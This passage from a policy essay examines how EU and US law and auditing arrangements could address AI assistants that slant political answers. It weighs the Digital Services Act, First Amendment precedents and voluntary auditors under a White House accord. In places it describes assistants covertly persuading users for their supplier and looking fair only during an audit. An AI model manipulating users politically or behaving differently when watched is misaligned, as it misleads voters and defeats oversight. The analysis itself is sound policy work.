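The Digital Services Act is better suited to this kind of harm. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to assess their effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", whether or not the content is false. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. These duties clearly apply to Google's search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but the duties apply to a service only after the Commission designates it.

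The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied in full since October 2025, also apply whether or not a message is true. An advertiser must label a political message and say who paid for it. If a party paid a supplier to have its assistant argue against the wealth tax, the rules would very likely apply. They might also apply to a supplier that did this for its own reasons, because they cover in-house messages designed to influence legislation. The supplier could reply that its assistant was only answering questions. Google and Meta responded to the rules by ending political advertising in the EU, and a supplier might respond by having its assistant stop discussing politics.

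### American law

US law gives truthful political speech much stronger protection. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence most referendums. The companies in that case wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax. A law that forbade an AI company from arguing against such a tax would face an obvious challenge under this precedent.

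A law that required balance would also be hard to defend under the First Amendment. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspapers that attacked them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that a state can't pursue what it considers a better balance of speech by interfering with how private platforms select it. Suppliers would argue that shaping an assistant's answers is the same kind of editorial choice.

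Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was. Even if the output isn't speech, the company's instructions to the model might be, and users may have a right to receive the answers.

Disclosure laws have a better chance of surviving in court. Courts often let the government require businesses to state plain facts about what they sell, and the date a system prompt was changed looks like such a fact. But in 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A law that made suppliers explain their idea of political balance could fail for the same reason.

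A supplier might also face legal action for breaking its own promises. An article in The New Republic describes a legal theory from an executive order that Donald Trump signed in 2020. Under this theory, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat content moderation that contradicts a platform's public promises as an "unfair or deceptive" practice. If a supplier promised not to use selective emphasis and secretly used it, the promise would be false even if every answer was true. This might be the most practical way to apply US law to accurate persuasion. However, a supplier could avoid it by promising nothing, and a president could pressure the FTC to pursue only companies whose answers the president disliked.

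Metaxa and Engler cite a review by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, that found states had proposed laws on election misinformation from chatbots but enacted none. Those proposals target misinformation, so even if enacted they would not cover accurate persuasion. A proposed White House framework, listed in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, would override state AI laws.

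### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now makes Grok, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight each company should have under the accord: internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

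The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The promises remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

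Political influence doesn't appear to be within their scope. Mascellino lists the risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems. The list may not be complete, and the controls must also monitor models' "alignment", which could in principle include political slant. But an assistant that slants its answers because its owner told it to is doing what its owner wants, so an auditor who checked only whether the company's controls worked could find no fault with them.

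Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, would get access similar to an employee's and publish its findings. People with that kind of access could read system prompts and rater instructions, which the Princeton researchers could not. But Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questions whether this approach will create meaningful oversight.

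More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such arrangements credible. The signatories want evaluators to control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want several organisations with different expertise to work at each company. If one of them specialised in political influence, it could fill the gap that the accord leaves.

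### Who appoints the auditor and what follows a bad finding

An auditor who depends on the supplier for future contracts has a reason to be lenient, even if the auditor's pay doesn't depend on the result. An independent auditor avoids that problem but may not have access to the records, and may have no one to report to who has the power to act.

| Auditor | Who chooses it | Inside access | What follows a bad finding |
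|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers, as at Princeton | The researchers themselves | None | Publicity |
| An auditor under the White House accord | The supplier | Whatever the supplier allows | A report to the supplier's own board |
| An auditor under the Digital Services Act | The platform, within legal limits | Required by law | The platform must respond within a month, and the Commission can fine it |

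The European arrangement is the strongest of these, although the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars fees that depend on the outcome and limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor. A platform that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, and someone outside the platform can make it act on the findings, with fines of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Without such a power, an audit mostly reveals domination. Publicity makes a slant riskier for the supplier, which reduces its impunity somewhat, but the supplier still decides whether to change anything. A good result shows only that the assistant was fair during the audit, and the supplier could rewrite the system prompt the next day. A supplier could even use the certificate to persuade users to stop checking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that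 a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

An audit would reduce domination more if a public body chose the auditors and paid them from a levy on all large suppliers. The auditors could monitor answers continuously, inspect the instructions without notice, and ask a court to suspend a change. The court should be able to stop a hidden instruction but not dictate what the assistant says about taxes, since that would give the government much of the power that the supplier lost. In the United States, even the court's limited power might not survive a free-speech challenge.

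Auditing would also have to be quick. The Princeton researchers finished collecting answers on 3 November 2026, the day of the midterms, and published their first results on 9 November. That is very fast for academic research, but it was still after the election.
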